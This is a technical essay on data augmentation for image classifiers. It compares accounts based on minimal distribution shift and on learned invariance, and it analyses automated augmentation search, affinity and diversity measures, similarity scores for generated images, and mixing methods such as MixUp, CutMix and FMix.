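One advantage of the minimal-shift account is that engineers can act on it. They can search automatically for augmentations that keep the data close to the originals, and they can end training on clean data to undo any remaining shift. Both methods raise accuracy, but the small shift may not be the reason. When researchers directly measured the shift caused by several hundred augmentations, its size was a poor predictor of which ones helped.

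### Searching for augmentations that match the clean data

AutoAugment, an early automated search, applies pairs of standard operations, such as a rotation and then a change of contrast. Each operation has a probability and a strength. The search trains a network on each candidate set of pairs and uses its validation accuracy to choose the next candidate. The search requires no assumption about distribution shift, but it took about 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10.

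Lim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fast AutoAugment*, replaced most of that training with a test of similarity. They split the training set in two and trained a network $m$ on one part without the candidate augmentations. They then applied each candidate policy $\mathcal{T}$ to the other part, $D_A$, and kept the policies on which the network was most accurate:

$$\mathcal{T}_* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{T}}\; \mathcal{A}\big(m, \mathcal{T}(D_A)\big),$$

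where $\mathcal{A}(m, D)$ is the accuracy of $m$ on the dataset $D$. The network's accuracy on the clean version of $D_A$ is the same for every candidate, so this amounts to ranking policies by affinity.

The search on CIFAR-10 took 3.5 GPU hours, on a newer type of GPU, and the results were about as good as AutoAugment's. The test error of a Wide ResNet, a common image network, fell from 3.9% to 2.7%, compared with 2.6% for AutoAugment. On ImageNet, the error of a ResNet-50 fell from 23.7% to 22.4%, the same as with AutoAugment.

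Oddly, this objective works even though leaving every image unaltered is one of the options. A policy can beat that option only if the network is more accurate on the altered images than on clean ones. Lim and colleagues expect their policies to achieve this, but networks are usually less accurate on altered images, so a perfect search might well return almost no augmentation. The actual search tries 200 candidates at a time, keeps the best ten and merges the winners from several rounds. Accuracy improved as the number of operation pairs in the final policy grew to between 100 and 125, which suggests that variety matters as well as closeness.

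A better comparison is with RandAugment, which draws its operations at random from a similar list and doesn't match distributions. *DivAug* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) lists results for both methods. RandAugment and Fast AutoAugment both reach 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the larger of two Wide ResNets, and both reach 77.6% on ImageNet. RandAugment does better on CIFAR-100 (83.3% to 82.7%) and worse on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network (96.1% to 96.4%). Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the list of operations, which people chose because they rarely change what a picture shows.

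Later searches measured closeness differently. *Faster AutoAugment* (2019) trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the distance between original and augmented images, and adjusts the policy to reduce it. *Deep AutoAugment* (2022) compares gradients instead of images, picking policies whose augmented images would push the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as a batch of original data. An augmented image can meet this criterion even if it looks very different from the originals. *Data Augmentation For Small Object using Fast AutoAugment* (2025) still uses the older criterion, applying it to methods that copy small objects and paste them elsewhere in a picture.

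### Finishing training on clean data

*Data Augmentation Revisited*, which recommends ending training on clean data, tested the idea on several datasets. In the main CIFAR experiments, a network trained for 400 passes over the data with a strong augmentation, then for 50 more at a low learning rate with only crops and flips. The table gives results for a small residual network on CIFAR-100, with losses from the end of the first 400 passes.

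| First-stage augmentation | Loss on augmented training data | Loss on clean training data | Test accuracy after first stage | Test accuracy after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 0.003 | 0.0011 | 75.79% | 76.06% |
| MixUp | 1.356 | 0.098 | 78.95% | 80.85% |
| CutMix | 0.785 | 0.014 | 79.75% | 80.46% |
| AutoAugment | 0.245 | 0.0009 | 79.33% | 80.09% |

(For the first row, refinement meant removing the crops and flips as well.) The gains were smaller on ImageNet, at 0.1 to 0.4 points.

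Longer training doesn't fully explain the gains. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with AutoAugment for 600 passes reached 97.81% accuracy, while one trained with it for 550 passes and then refined for 50 reached 97.97%.

MixUp has the largest gap between augmented and clean loss and gains the most from refinement, as one would expect if refinement repairs a distribution shift. AutoAugment's gain of 0.76 points is harder to explain this way, because its network already had a lower loss on clean training images before refinement than the network trained on crops and flips alone, which left little to repair. Removing the crops and flips led to a gain of 0.27 points on CIFAR-100 but a loss of 0.15 on CIFAR-10.

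The order of training also matters for the minimal-shift account. The network in the first row does worst by more than three points, even after refinement, although its data were always closest to the originals. If closeness were all that counted, it would do best. The other networks must have learned something from the strong augmentation that they retained when training returned to clean data.

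The paper's own explanation is close to the invariance account. It divides the features a network can detect into major ones, which are highly informative about the class, and minor ones, which are not. A strong augmentation works if it preserves the major features and varies the minor ones, because training then reduces the weight on them. Inverting the colours of a house number produces colours that may never occur in the dataset, but the digit remains legible and the augmentation helps. Mirroring the digit is a mistake because its direction is a major feature.

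Which features are minor depends on the task. The paper used ImageNet networks as the starting point for object detectors, which must locate objects as well as name them. Detectors built on an ordinary network scored 72.0 on a standard measure of precision. Those built on a network trained with MixUp scored only 67.4, although that network was the better classifier. After refinement on clean data, the score rose to 73.3. The paper suggests that MixUp had led the network to ignore location and that the clean data reversed this.

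### Correcting the size of objects

Random crops also cause a shift between training and test images. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) calculates the crop sizes for a typical ImageNet setup. Each training crop covers between 8% and 100% of the picture, 54% on average, and the software resizes it to a fixed size. At test time, the software takes a central crop with seven-eighths of the width and height, about 77% of the area of a square picture. Enlarging a smaller crop to the same size makes its objects look bigger, so the network trains on larger objects than it later has to recognise.

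*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) adapts a trained network to the test resolution by retraining its final classifier and normalisation layers. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) applied this correction to a family of efficient image networks in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy: FixEfficientNet*. Their smallest model reached 79.3% accuracy on ImageNet, half a point better than a version of the same network trained on 300 million additional unlabelled images, although the two training procedures also differed in other ways.

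The retraining both adapts the network to a new resolution and gives two parts of it extra training. The 2019 paper isolates the effect of crop style by retraining the same layers on each kind of crop. Switching from training-style to test-style crops added between 0 and 1.1 points at six test resolutions. This correction brings the training data closer to the *test* data, so it would make sense even if the minimal-shift account were false.

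### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested the minimal-shift account more directly, by measuring the shift and the accuracy of many augmentations. Their measure of shift is affinity. Let $m$ be a reference model trained on clean data, $D_{\text{val}}$ a clean validation set, and $D'_{\text{val}}$ the same set after applying augmentation $a$ once to each image. Then

$$\text{affinity}(a) = \mathcal{A}(m, D'_{\text{val}}) - \mathcal{A}(m, D_{\text{val}}).$$

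If the reference model gets 90% of clean images right and 72% of augmented ones, the affinity is −18 points. An affinity of zero means the model is equally accurate on both.

Affinity doesn't measure changes to the data that leave the model's answers the same. Suppose two equally common classes form round clouds of points in a plane, centred at $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, with standard deviation 1 in each direction. A model that classifies points by the sign of the first coordinate is right 97.7% of the time. If an augmentation moves every point up by 3, the KL divergence from the original data is $3^2/2 = 4.5$, but no answer changes, so the affinity is zero. Moving every point 3 to the right instead gives the same KL divergence, but most of the left-hand cloud crosses the boundary, so accuracy drops to about 58% and the affinity is about −40 points.

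This makes affinity more relevant to classification than a plain distance between distributions. But affinity is also a less pure measure of shift, because it partly depends on which invariances the reference model already has.

The second measure, diversity, is the average final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation:

$$\text{diversity}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{D'_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{train}}\big].$$

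A more varied training set should be harder to fit. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also considered two alternatives, the number of steps a model needs to reach 97% training accuracy and the entropy of the augmented image given the original, which can be computed without training a model. A mirror flip with probability one half has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and a flip applied to every image has an entropy of zero. The three measures agreed well for some augmentations, but entropy agreed less clearly with the other two for rotations and shears of varying strength.

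### Results for 427 augmentations

The study covered 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Most were single operations, such as rotations, colour changes and patches of noise, applied at various strengths and probabilities. Some combined flips, crops and Cutout. The clean baseline accuracy was 89.7% on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten training runs, and 76.06% on ImageNet, from a single run. The ImageNet "clean" data already included random crops, so the gains there were small and the results are weaker evidence about augmentation as a whole.

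Among the augmentations that helped, affinity was a poor predictor of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, several had an affinity below −15 points, meaning the reference model's accuracy was more than 15 points lower on the augmented images than on clean ones, yet training with them beat the clean baseline by more than 2 points. One rotated images by 45 degrees half the time, and another was Cutout with a square that can hide a quarter of the picture.

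Diversity alone didn't predict accuracy either, but a pattern appeared when the researchers plotted it with affinity. Among augmentations with similar diversity, those with higher affinity did consistently better. Among those with similar affinity, higher diversity was generally better. So the shift does seem to reduce accuracy, but the benefit of diversity can outweigh that harm. This resembles the trade-off that Bouyahia and colleagues later derived, although their bound uses terms other than affinity and diversity. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues don't give a formula for predicting accuracy from the two measures, so someone with a new augmentation can compare its affinity and diversity with those of others but can't calculate the accuracy it will produce.

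The pattern is easiest to see when only the probability of an augmentation changes. The researchers rotated CIFAR-10 images by 60 degrees, in a random direction, with a probability $p$ between 10% and 90%. Affinity fell in a straight line as $p$ rose. It has to, apart from sampling noise, because only the rotated share of the validation set can change the reference model's score:

$$\text{affinity}(p) = p\,\big(\mathcal{A}_{\text{rotated}} - \mathcal{A}_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

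Accuracy rose at first and then fell, with its peak at an intermediate probability.

This is some of the best evidence in the study that shift is harmful, because the transformation stays the same. At both 50% and 90%, the network trains on upright and tilted versions of the same pictures and can learn the same invariance. Variety also barely changes, with entropy falling only from 1.04 to 0.95. But the affinity becomes 1.8 times as negative, and upright pictures, the kind in the test set, shrink from half of the training data to a tenth.

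### Static augmentation and switching off midway

The study also compared dynamic augmentation with static augmentation, where each training image gets one fixed alteration. Static augmentation gave lower accuracy than clean data except with some crops, where the gain was smaller than the statistical error. Whenever the augmentation had any randomness, the dynamic version did better than the static one.

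The two versions of an augmentation have the same affinity by definition, because the formula applies the augmentation to each validation image once. The same measured shift therefore accompanies a gain in one case and a loss in the other, so shift can't be the only explanation. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps only if it increases the number of distinct training images. That is reasonable, but a network trained on static data also never gets two versions of the same picture, so it has less opportunity to learn to give them the same answer. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of learned invariance.

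In further runs, the researchers switched the augmentation off partway through and finished training on clean data. They tried several switching points for each augmentation and kept the best. Turning every picture upside down throughout training cut CIFAR-10 accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so for only the first third of training raised the final accuracy above the clean baseline. This switch came earlier than in *Data Augmentation Revisited*, where the clean stage came near the end.

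For many harmful augmentations, switching them off during training only restored the accuracy of training on clean data, as expected from removing a shift. Other cases need a different explanation, because augmentations with the same affinity gained different amounts from being switched off. For example, mirroring every image adds no variety, since each image always appears the same way round, but the original images are new to the network when the mirroring stops. Mirroring every image and stopping at the right time worked better than the usual practice of mirroring half the images throughout training.

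Picking the best of several switching points makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are, particularly on ImageNet, where the researchers chose the point by test accuracy.

### The trouble with measuring diversity by training loss

Affinity can be measured for any number of augmentations with one reference model. Diversity requires training a new model with each augmentation, and a quick check of that model on the test set would give the accuracy that diversity is meant to explain. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that measuring diversity takes as much work as measuring accuracy, and present diversity as a tool for understanding.

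A high training loss can also have causes other than useful variety. If an augmentation blanks out every picture, the network can only guess, and its high loss would count as very high diversity. With MixUp, part of the loss comes from the mixed labels. When a label is half "cat" and half "truck", even a perfect answer has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so comparing MixUp's diversity with that of a rotation is misleading. Affinity is also problematic for mixing augmentations, and a later section covers a counterexample that uses MixUp and FMix.

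Liu and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids most of this. Take several altered versions of an image and let the vector $\hat p_j$ hold the probabilities that a model gives to each class for version $j$. Their Variance Diversity is the average squared distance from the mean answer $\bar p$:

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \lVert \hat p_j - \bar p\, \rVert^2.$$

If the model gives "cat" and "truck" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one version of an image and 0.5 and 0.5 for another, the mean is 0.7 and 0.3. Each answer is at a squared distance of $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$ from the mean, so the Variance Diversity is 0.08. An engineer can calculate this before training with the augmentation, using a model trained on clean data and no labels. The measure is based on Dao and colleagues' result that augmentation penalises outputs that vary between versions of an image. A high value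 means that the model is not yet invariant to the changes.

Their method, DivAug, makes eight random versions of each image and trains on four of them. It picks the four one at a time, favouring versions whose probabilities are far from those of the versions already chosen. In a comparison of five augmentation methods on CIFAR-10, DivAug had the lowest affinity, the highest diversity and the best accuracy, at 96.9%. Fast AutoAugment, which explicitly favours high affinity, reached 96.4%. RandAugment was an exception to the trend, with more diversity than Fast AutoAugment but lower accuracy. Liu et al. suggest that its lower affinity may explain this and that there may be a "sweet spot" between the two measures.

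Five methods are too few to establish a relationship, and DivAug also had the advantage of training on four versions of every image at each step, which takes an estimated 4.5 times as much computation as RandAugment. With the four versions chosen at random, a larger network reached 97.7% on CIFAR-10, about halfway between RandAugment's 97.3% and DivAug's 98.1%. On CIFAR-100, random choice only matched RandAugment, at 83.3%, while DivAug reached 84.2%. So choosing diverse versions seems to help, but extra training probably explains part of the CIFAR-10 result.

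*Diversity-Oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to text. The researchers trained a language model to paraphrase sentences, favoring wordings far from the original. They report an average gain of 10.52% across 12 datasets, more than three percentage points ahead of the next-best method. They also report that the paraphrases kept a high affinity, but they define affinity differently, as the inverse of how far each class's average position moves in a numerical representation of the text. By this definition, paraphrases scattered widely but evenly around the old average would have a very high affinity, even if a reference model classified them poorly. The method also discards the least informative training examples, so the gain isn't due to diversity alone.

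### Similarity scores for generated images

Generated images differ from transformed images. A rotated photograph has a known original and a known change, so one can ask whether the change affects the label. A generated image usually has neither. It may show a new object, reproduce a training image almost exactly, or have the wrong label. It doesn't train any invariance that an engineer could name in advance. If similarity fails to predict the value of generated images, that counts against a general minimal-shift account but doesn't support the invariance account.

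The usual similarity score is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. A network trained on ImageNet turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and the score compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of those numbers for real ($r$) and synthetic ($s$) images:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_s \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_s - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_s)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower score means more similar sets. Labels don't enter the formula.

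Wallace, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric*, tested FID on retinal scans. They trained networks to outline pockets of fluid, starting from 650 real scans and adding either generated scans or ordinary augmentations such as flips, blur and noise. They trained at least 30 networks for each data point and scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. Very dissimilar generated scans barely helped, no matter how many they added. Moderately similar ones helped at first, but the benefit shrank once the training set passed about 1,000 images. The most similar ones gave the largest and most stable gains.

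When they fitted curves to a wider set of results, however, the best-fitting curve for generated scans rose and then fell. The gain in overlap peaked at about 0.04 to 0.06, at an FID of roughly 93 to 109 depending on how many scans they added. Below that FID, greater similarity went with smaller gains. The researchers think the generator had most likely memorised some of its training scans, so its most realistic output contained little new information, much like an exact copy of the training set.

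Ordinary augmentations followed a separate curve, so sets with the same FID could give different gains depending on how the images were made. The evidence for the hump was weaker for these augmentations, and in one case a straight line fitted better. The exact peak is uncertain even for generated scans, because few sets had a low FID and the network used to compute FID was never trained on medical images.

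In *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026) ran a broader test with YOLOv11, a recent object detector. They used six image generators and three datasets, showing pedestrians, potted plants and traffic signs. They added generated images equal in number to 10% to 150% of the real training set, and people checked and corrected the labels.

For detectors trained from scratch, the best generated sets improved the score by 7.6% for pedestrians, 30.6% for potted plants and 1.5% for traffic signs. Detectors pretrained on a large set of real photographs gained at most 1.3%. When the researchers repeated two of those comparisons with different random seeds, the gains were indistinguishable from zero.

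They then tested whether similarity scores could identify the better generators. Because the amount of added data can affect both the similarity score and the detector's performance, they removed the linear trend with amount from both and correlated the residuals. For potted plants, sets closer to the real images tended to give better detection, with a correlation of about −0.47 between one distance measure and the detection score. For traffic signs, such relationships were weaker and sometimes reversed. No single measure predicted detection performance across all three datasets and both ways of initializing the detector. For the pretrained detectors, almost no correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

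Noisy measurements may explain part of this failure. To compare sets of equal size, Marian and colleagues calculated each distance from fewer than 180 real and 180 generated images at a time and averaged the results over five draws. That is a small sample for estimating the covariance of 2,048 numbers, and noise in the score would weaken any correlation with accuracy.

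## What does mixing two images teach a network?

Networks trained on blends of two images, such as a cat and a truck, usually classify ordinary photographs better, even though the blends look like neither original. As the first section noted, the minimal-shift account has trouble explaining this. The invariance account does too, because the label changes along with the picture, so the network doesn't seem to be learning to ignore anything. A short algebraic argument partly reconciles mixing with the invariance account.

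### MixUp, CutMix and FMix

Write each label as a vector of class probabilities, so that with two classes "arrowhead" is $(1, 0)$ and "bar" is $(0, 1)$. MixUp takes two training examples and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and forms

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda) y_2.$$

The weight is random and usually comes from a Beta$(a, a)$ distribution, which is symmetric around one half. At $a = 1$ every weight is equally likely. Smaller values of $a$ favour weights near 0 or 1, so most mixed images look much like one of the two originals. *Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2020) gives 0.2 and 0.4 as values of $a$ that improve accuracy on ImageNet.

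CutMix and FMix mix the labels in the same way but take each pixel from one image only. They use a mask $m$ of zeros and ones whose average is $\lambda$:

$$\tilde x = m \odot x_1 + (1-m)\odot x_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In CutMix the zeros form a rectangle with sides $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image. For a CIFAR picture and $\lambda = 0.7$, that is a square about 17.5 pixels wide.

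Harris, Marcu and colleagues introduced FMix in *Understanding and Enhancing Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (2020). To make a mask, FMix generates random noise, weakens its high frequencies so that only broad light and dark areas remain, and sets the brightest share $\lambda$ of the pixels to one. The mask is usually a few large, irregular blobs. Harris and colleagues thought a network could learn to recognise CutMix's straight horizontal and vertical edges, so they wanted FMix's edges to vary too much for a network to learn.

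Here are all three methods on the arrowhead and the vertical bar from the first section, with the arrowhead as $x_1$ and $\lambda = 0.7$:

$$\text{MixUp} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&2.4&5.6\\ 0&8&5.6\\ 0&2.4&5.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{CutMix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&8&0\\ 0&8&8\\ 0&0&8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{FMix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&8&0\\ 0&8&0\\ 0&0&8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The MixUp label is 0.7 arrowhead and 0.3 bar. Nine pixels can't be split 70 to 30, so the CutMix and FMix masks each take six pixels from the arrowhead and three from the bar, and their labels are two-thirds arrowhead and one-third bar. CutMix replaces the top row of the arrowhead. FMix replaces an L-shaped blob in the top right corner, and the resulting picture differs from the bar in two pixels and from the arrowhead in three, even though its label is mostly arrowhead. The share of pixels is only a rough guide to the share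 of content, although Harris and colleagues found no significant gain from a version of FMix that gave more weight to the centre of the picture.

### From two labels to one

MixUp trains a network to shift its output from one label to the other as the image shifts from one picture to the other, rather than to keep its output unchanged. But the training objective can also be written with a single label for each mixed image.

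The cross-entropy loss is $\ell(p, y) = -\sum_c y_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. It is linear in the label, so

$$\ell\big(f(\tilde x), \tilde y\big) = \lambda\, \ell\big(f(\tilde x), y_1\big) + (1-\lambda)\, \ell\big(f(\tilde x), y_2\big).$$

The right-hand side is also the average loss if one tosses a biased coin, keeps the first label with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise keeps the second. Let $w$ be the weight of the image whose label survives. An image with a large weight is more likely to keep its label, so the density of $w$ is the original Beta density multiplied by $w$:

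$$w \cdot w^{a-1}(1-w)^{a-1} = w^{a}(1-w)^{a-1}.$$

Up to a constant, this is the density of Beta$(a+1, a)$. By symmetry it doesn't matter which of the two images kept its label, so we can call that image $x_1$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim \text{Beta}(a,a)}\big[\ell(f(\tilde x), \tilde y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{Beta}(a+1,a)}\big[\ell\big(f(w x_1 + (1-w)x_2),\, y_1\big)\big],$$

with both sides also averaged over random pairs of examples. Harris and colleagues credit the argument to Ferenc Huszár, who published it in 2017. Shimada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Data Interpolating Prediction*, state the same result for any loss that is linear in the label.

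In this form, mixing closely resembles an ordinary transformation. The network receives $x_1$ with another image laid over it and is trained to predict the label of $x_1$, which has an average weight of $(a+1)/(2a+1)$ in the mix, or two-thirds at $a = 1$. So one can describe MixUp as training the network to ignore a second image that is fainter on average, which is a useful invariance if photographs contain clutter.

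The description is only partly right, because the kept image is sometimes the fainter one. At $a = 1$ the density of $w$ is $2w$, so $w$ is below one half a quarter of the time. At $a = 0.2$ this happens about a tenth of the time, and at $a = 2$ almost a third. The network cannot determine from the mixed image which label was kept. A mix of 70% cat and 30% truck will be labeled "cat" in 70% of such cases, so the best prediction is still 0.7 and 0.3, as in ordinary MixUp. A network that achieved the lowest possible loss would therefore not be invariant to the second image, because its output would change in proportion to that image's weight. It still would not switch from "cat" to "truck" because of a faint trace of a truck.

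A different labelling rule does require full invariance. *Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* gives each mix the label of the image with the larger weight, following earlier work by Inoue. Under this rule, the correct output stays the same as the second image's weight rises from zero to just under a half. The paper mixes images this way to protect private training images, and it reports that leaving the labels unmixed only slightly reduces MixUp's accuracy benefit. If so, most of the benefit doesn't depend on training the network to output the mixing proportions.

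### Why the one-label version does worse

The two objectives are equal on average, but when Marcu and Prügel-Bennett trained VGG16, an older convolutional network, MixUp did better than training without mixing and the one-label version did worse. On CIFAR-10, MixUp reached 93.79% accuracy, training without mixing 93.04% and the one-label version 92.40%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 72.60%, 71.70% and 69.00%.

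One possible cause is the choice of weights. The equality holds only if the one-label version draws its weights from Beta$(a+1, a)$. With the original Beta$(a, a)$, the surviving label would belong to the fainter image half the time, so it would carry no information about which image was stronger. The network would then learn to give "cat" and "truck" equal probability for every mix of the two. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett describe their version as equivalent to Huszár's reformulated objective, which implies weights from Beta$(a+1, a)$.

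Shimada and colleagues state explicitly that they used Beta$(a+1, a)$, and they found a gap too. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Experiment | No mixing | Mixed labels | One label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, VGG16 | 93.04% | 93.79% | 92.40% |
| Shimada and colleagues, VGG16, $a=1$ | 93.22% | 94.26% | 93.95% |
| Shimada and colleagues, VGG16, $a=2$ | 93.22% | 94.15% | 93.19% |
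| Shimada and colleagues, ResNet-18, $a=1$ | 94.32% | 95.64% | 95.17% |
| Shimada and colleagues, ResNet-18, $a=2$ | 94.32% | 95.34% | 94.16% |

The comparison isn't exact, because Shimada and colleagues also mixed the test images in the last two columns, blending each one with random training images 500 times and averaging the network's answers. That may be why their one-label network beats training without mixing at $a = 1$ and Marcu and Prügel-Bennett's doesn't. Still, wrong weights can't fully explain the gap, since it persists when the weights are right. Harris and colleagues also report that the one-label version did consistently worse in their experiments.

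Noise in the training steps is a more likely cause. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 on a mix with $\lambda = 0.7$. With mixed labels, the gradient with respect to the network's raw score for "cat" is $0.7 - 0.7 = 0$, so the step leaves that score unchanged. With one label, the gradient is $0.7 - 1 = -0.3$ in the 70% of cases where the label is "cat", and $0.7 - 0 = 0.7$ in the rest. These gradients average to zero, but each step pushes the network away from the right answer. The results at $a = 2$ fit this explanation. There, the single label belongs to the fainter image more often, and the one-label version loses its whole advantage over no mixing. Its training error is also higher, at 2.08% for VGG16 against 0.72% with mixed labels.

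This counts slightly against the idea that gradient noise explains why augmentation helps, since extra noise with the same average does harm here. The gap is also weaker evidence about invariance than it looks. Both versions have the same best possible network, so the gap reflects how training gets there more than what mixing teaches.

### Linear behaviour between examples

"mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" proposes a different explanation, that MixUp encourages a network to behave linearly between training examples and that this is a good default where there is no data. If the network answers "cat" for one picture and "truck" for another, its answer should change at a steady rate as the first picture is blended into the second.

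Summers and Dinneen (2018), in *Improved Mixed-Example Data Augmentation*, tested whether the mixing has to be linear. They devised 14 alternatives, most of them nonlinear. One puts the top of one image above the bottom of the other. Another takes each pixel at random from one of the two images, and a third adds noise to the mixing weight so that it varies across the image. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, a set of object photographs. Almost all the methods beat training without mixing, and several beat the existing linear methods. They conclude that linearity is useful but not required.

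Their methods do keep the labels proportional to each picture's share, so the network could still be learning to report those proportions. But Harris and colleagues describe experiments by Liang and colleagues in which accuracy changed only mildly when the labels were mixed in random proportions unrelated to the images. Liang and colleagues did find that mismatched proportions can regularise a network so strongly that it underfits. Together with the majority-label rule, these results suggest that most of the benefit comes from what mixing does to the pictures. The next section covers an experiment by Marcu and Prügel-Bennett that mixes in pictures from another dataset without using that dataset's labels.

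### Shrinkage towards the average image

*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) offers another way of rewriting MixUp. Every mix has a dominant image, so one can attach each mix to its dominant image and restrict the weight to values between one half and one. Call this weight $\theta$. The loss for training example $i$ is then an average over random partners $j$ of

$$\ell\big(f(\theta x_i + (1-\theta)x_j),\; \theta y_i + (1-\theta)y_j\big), \qquad \tfrac12 \le \theta \le 1.$$

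Unlike the one-label version, this one keeps both labels. Now average the mixed picture itself over all partners. Writing $\bar x$ for the average training image and $\bar\theta$ for the average weight gives

$$\bar\theta x_i + (1-\bar\theta)\bar x = \bar x + \bar\theta\,(x_i - \bar x).$$

Mixing moves each example towards the average image. At $a = 1$, $\bar\theta$ is three-quarters, so a pixel with brightness 8 in a dataset with an average of 4 appears on average with brightness 7. The labels move towards the average label in the same way. With ten equally common classes, the average label for a cat is 0.775 "cat" and 0.025 for each other class. This resembles label smoothing, a standard technique that makes networks less overconfident by training them on slightly uncertain labels. At $a = 0.2$, $\bar\theta$ is about 0.9 and the effect is much weaker.

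The rest of MixUp is random variation around these shrunken points, which averages to zero. Noise of this kind penalises a network whose output changes sharply with small changes to its input. The noise points towards other training images rather than equally in all directions, so it mostly varies the picture in ways that real pictures vary. On this explanation, MixUp combines a systematic shift with a form of regularisation. However, noise is usually converted into an explicit penalty by approximating the loss near each point, which assumes the noise is small, and in MixUp the second image can have almost half the weight.

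If shrinkage does harm, it is because the test images are not shrunk too. The method of Shimada and colleagues allows a check, because their mixed-label networks train exactly as MixUp does and differ only in mixing the test images as well. At $a = 1$, this cut VGG16's error on CIFAR-100 from 26.58% to 25.48% and ResNet-18's from 22.58% to 21.97%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were 0.1 points or less, and at $a = 2$ the error rose slightly.

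Averaging 500 predictions often helps by itself, so the mismatch between mixed training images and clean test images may hurt accuracy even less than these figures suggest. In *Data Augmentation Revisited*, finishing training on clean data produced a larger gain of 1.9 points for MixUp on CIFAR-100, but that also involved further training and a different network. Either way, the harm from the mismatch is smaller than the benefit of mixing. In Shimada and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, MixUp tested on clean images still beat training without mixing by 2.1 to 2.7 points.

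### Blending and masking have different effects

These explanations were made for blending, and Harris and colleagues think that masking works differently. A convolutional network starts by processing small patches of a picture. In a MixUp image, every patch contains two pictures, but in a CutMix or FMix image, nearly every patch comes from one picture, and only patches along the edges of the mask contain both. So a masked picture may look bizarre to a person, but its patches may still be only a small distribution shift for the network's early layers.

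To test it, they trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short random code and then reconstruct it. They trained one on clean CIFAR-10 images and others on mixed images, then estimated how much information each network's codes contained about clean test images. The estimate should stay high if training on mixed data teaches a network about the same things as real data. The table shows these estimates beside the accuracy of separate ResNet-18 classifiers.

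| Training images | Estimated information about clean images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 78.1 | 94.6% | 75.2% |
| MixUp | 70.4 | 95.7% | 77.4% |
| CutMix | 83.2 | 96.0% | 79.5% |
| FMix | 83.7 | 96.1% | 79.9% |

MixUp reduced the information and the two masking methods increased it. Harris and colleagues got the same ordering when they replaced the test images with reconstructions from the autoencoder trained on clean data, which gives a lower estimate. They conclude that MixUp pushes a network towards general features that survive compression, while masking preserves specific detail and makes the examples harder to memorise.

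Some of the apparent gain from masking could come from a weakness in their estimate. It measures how far the code for each picture lies from a standard bell-shaped distribution, but leaves out a correction for how far the codes as a whole lie from it. Training keeps that correction small for the pictures an autoencoder trains on, but the measurement uses clean pictures, which the mixed-data autoencoders saw only after mixing. The autoencoders also train without labels, so their codes needn't resemble what a classifier learns.

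Even taken at face value, the table gives the minimal-shift account only half of what it needs. Among the three mixing methods, those that preserve more information are more accurate. But MixUp preserves less than no mixing does and still adds one to two points of accuracy. In a larger network, a Wide ResNet, MixUp even did slightly better than FMix on CIFAR-10, at 96.60% to 96.38%. (The next section compares the two methods by affinity.)

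Harris and colleagues also alternated between two methods from batch to batch. FMix with MixUp reached 96.30% on CIFAR-10 and CutMix with MixUp 96.26%, while FMix with CutMix reached only 95.85%, below either method alone. This pattern is consistent with blending (MixUp) and masking (FMix and CutMix) having different effects. But the best pair beat FMix alone by only 0.16 percentage points, and the spread between runs was about 0.1.

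Blending can also fail badly. The researchers tested mixing on online comments labelled by type of abuse, turning words into vectors and mixing whole sentences. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect classifier scores 100, a recurrent network scored 96.2 without mixing, 96.3 with FMix and 62.0 with MixUp. An FMix sentence still consists of real words, but MixUp averages word vectors, and the average of two may not correspond to any word. It is also unclear what a network could learn by ignoring the word with less weight.

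### When a mix looks like a third class

A blend can also land on something that already has a different label. Take the left-pointing arrowhead and its mirror image in equal parts:

$$\tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&8\\ 0&8&8\\ 0&0&8 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} 8&0&0\\ 8&8&0\\ 8&0&0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4&0&4\\ 4&8&4\\ 4&0&4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is a letter H. If the task includes letters as well as arrowheads, the label "half left, half right" is wrong. Harris and colleagues attribute the general point to Guo and colleagues, who argued that mixed examples can contradict original ones and so degrade their quality.

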